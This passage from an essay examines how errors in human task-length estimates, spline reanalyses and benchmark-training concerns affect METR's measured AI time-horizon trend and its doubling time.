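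The two sets of task lengths in *WeirdML Time Horizons* are a good test of the derivation. With the language models' estimates of task length, horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 6.6 doublings in 32 months. If the author's shorter estimates cut the first horizon to a third and the last to an eighth, 1.4 of those doublings were false and the doubling time should be about six months instead of 4.8. That is close to the 5.7 months from the author's full calculation.

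Changing what a horizon means has a much larger effect. The human-relative horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, where a model's success curve crosses the human one, doubled more than three times as fast as METR's measure. Its level depends heavily on how reliable the human baseliners are. But in a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the essay's author argued that the projected date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026 if the baseliners were assumed to be better. The date can be fairly stable because this measure rises towards infinity as the slope of a model's success curve approaches that of the human curve, so a small improvement in the model takes it through an enormous range of horizons.

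### Equal ratios are not equal steps

The derivation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on 228 METR tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve whose steepness can vary, and used the same spline for all the AIs. A fuller version of their model also estimated each task's own difficulty and allowed related tasks to be similarly hard.

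To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the AIs' success on each group using only the other four. On average, both versions predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

An invented example shows how this affects the trend. Suppose that difficulty rises by one step with each doubling of human time, but by only a fifth of a step between 2 and 30 minutes, and that AIs improve by one step every six months.

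| Increase in horizon | Doublings | Steps of difficulty | Time needed | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20 months | 6 months |

Progress appears to speed up and then slow down, although the AIs improved at a constant rate. METR's straight line hides much of this variation, but it fits the success rates of the models in that range badly. The horizons that changed most were those METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly for models from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline gave nearly the same success curves.

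The human times may partly explain the flat stretch. On short tasks, METR's baseliners spent much of their time reading the instructions. Longer instructions add minutes to a person's time but make a task little harder for a language model. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation.

They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their statistical models never use the release dates, so the fit can't create a trend over time. They also calculated an ability score for each AI from its results on every task, which doesn't need converting into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). AIs' performance on METR's tasks has therefore improved steadily, regardless of the human times. The human times matter for converting that improvement into hours. A second flat stretch, among tasks of several days, would make horizons jump without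 much improvement in the AIs.

### The dispute over the trend

Witkin's critique of METR's method covers both the level and the growth of time horizons. His complaints about the small pool of baseliners, METR's use of its own contacts and the hourly pay are good reasons to distrust the exact horizon of any model, but they undermine the growth rate only if the resulting errors change with task length. Of his arguments, only the one that specialists would save the most time on long tasks clearly implies errors of that kind.

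In the January notes, Kwa credits his METR colleague Tom Cunningham with raising a related concern, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's researchers consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Over two years, that is a 100-fold increase instead of a ninefold one. For errors in task length to explain the whole difference, METR would have to have overstated the lengths of its longest tasks about 11-fold relative to the shorter ones. Individual estimates can be that far off, but an average error of 11-fold across many tasks is implausible. A threefold error is more plausible. It would reduce the 100-fold increase to 33-fold and raise the doubling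 time from 3.6 months to 4.7, which is still much faster than before 2024.

In its January update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of time-horizon growth rose. The new tasks may have given a better picture of the latest models, but the share of tasks with estimated lengths more than doubled, so the faster trend depends more on researchers' guesses.

Kwa's main reply, in METR's January notes, is that the long-run growth rate and the date when models reach a one-month horizon matter more than any model's exact horizon. He writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference equal to less than four months of progress at the recent rate.

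He makes a similar point about the other end of the trend, saying it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. This is only partly convincing. Counting from GPT-2 to o3, a 0.5-second horizon gives a doubling time of 5.4 months, while a 3-second horizon gives 6.7 months. The fitted line moves less than that because it also uses ten other models, but GPT-2 still influences it strongly because it is the earliest model.

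METR can also cite its comparison of domains, which found that horizons on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months. A commenter at Transformer, apparently Witkin, objects that these benchmarks share METR's flaws because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks.

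The objection about guessed times is sound, because people who guess tend to make similar mistakes. If annotators everywhere underestimate how long easy tasks take, as they did for SWE-bench Verified, every benchmark will show growth that is too fast. A range of two to six months is also too wide to confirm any particular doubling time. But the errors would have to be enormous to create exponential growth where none exists. Training for benchmarks makes models better at the tested tasks, so the horizons on those tasks really do grow, but the growth may not carry over to other work.

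Another weakness is the small number of relevant tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models reached in 2025. Training a model on work resembling a few of those tasks would raise its horizon considerably, even if every human time were perfect. This is a greater danger than random errors in the human times. If three people completed each of the 14 tasks, the average length would be accurate to within about 25%. A commenter replied that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and all of them lead to an exponential trend.

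In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth paths to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts differed greatly. Errors in the longest task lengths make it even harder to choose between the paths, because such errors can make steady growth look like acceleration or hide a real acceleration.

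### What no reanalysis can test

All these analyses start from METR's recorded task lengths, so they can't detect errors that the records don't reveal. The clearest example is the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, which would arise if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. METR's baselined software tasks run from about one minute to eight hours, a 480-fold range. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, γ would be 0.89. A measured doubling time of four months would then correspond to a true one of about 3.6 months, so METR would be understating the growth.

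The public data contain only one length per task and don't identify the people it is based on. Moss notes that a model of baseline errors built from these data will mostly reflect the modeler's own assumptions. METR has the individual attempts, but even it can't tell how fast someone would have been on tasks they never tried.

Estimated task lengths are harder to check because METR has no successful baselines for those tasks. Barry's noise correction assumes that the estimates are right on average. If METR's researchers overestimate the length of most long tasks by 50%, the correction would remove the random scatter around the inflated estimates but leave the overestimate in place.

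Changes in the reference population are also hard to detect. If reliance on AI assistants has made engineers 20% slower without them, timing people under the old ban on AI tools would inflate the lengths of METR's newer, longer tasks. This would overstate the newest models' time horizons by about a quarter of a doubling.

METR can run older models on both the old and the new suite, as it did for 14 models in January 2026, and check whether their horizons match. But those models fail nearly all of the longest new tasks, so their results can't show whether METR has the right lengths for those tasks.
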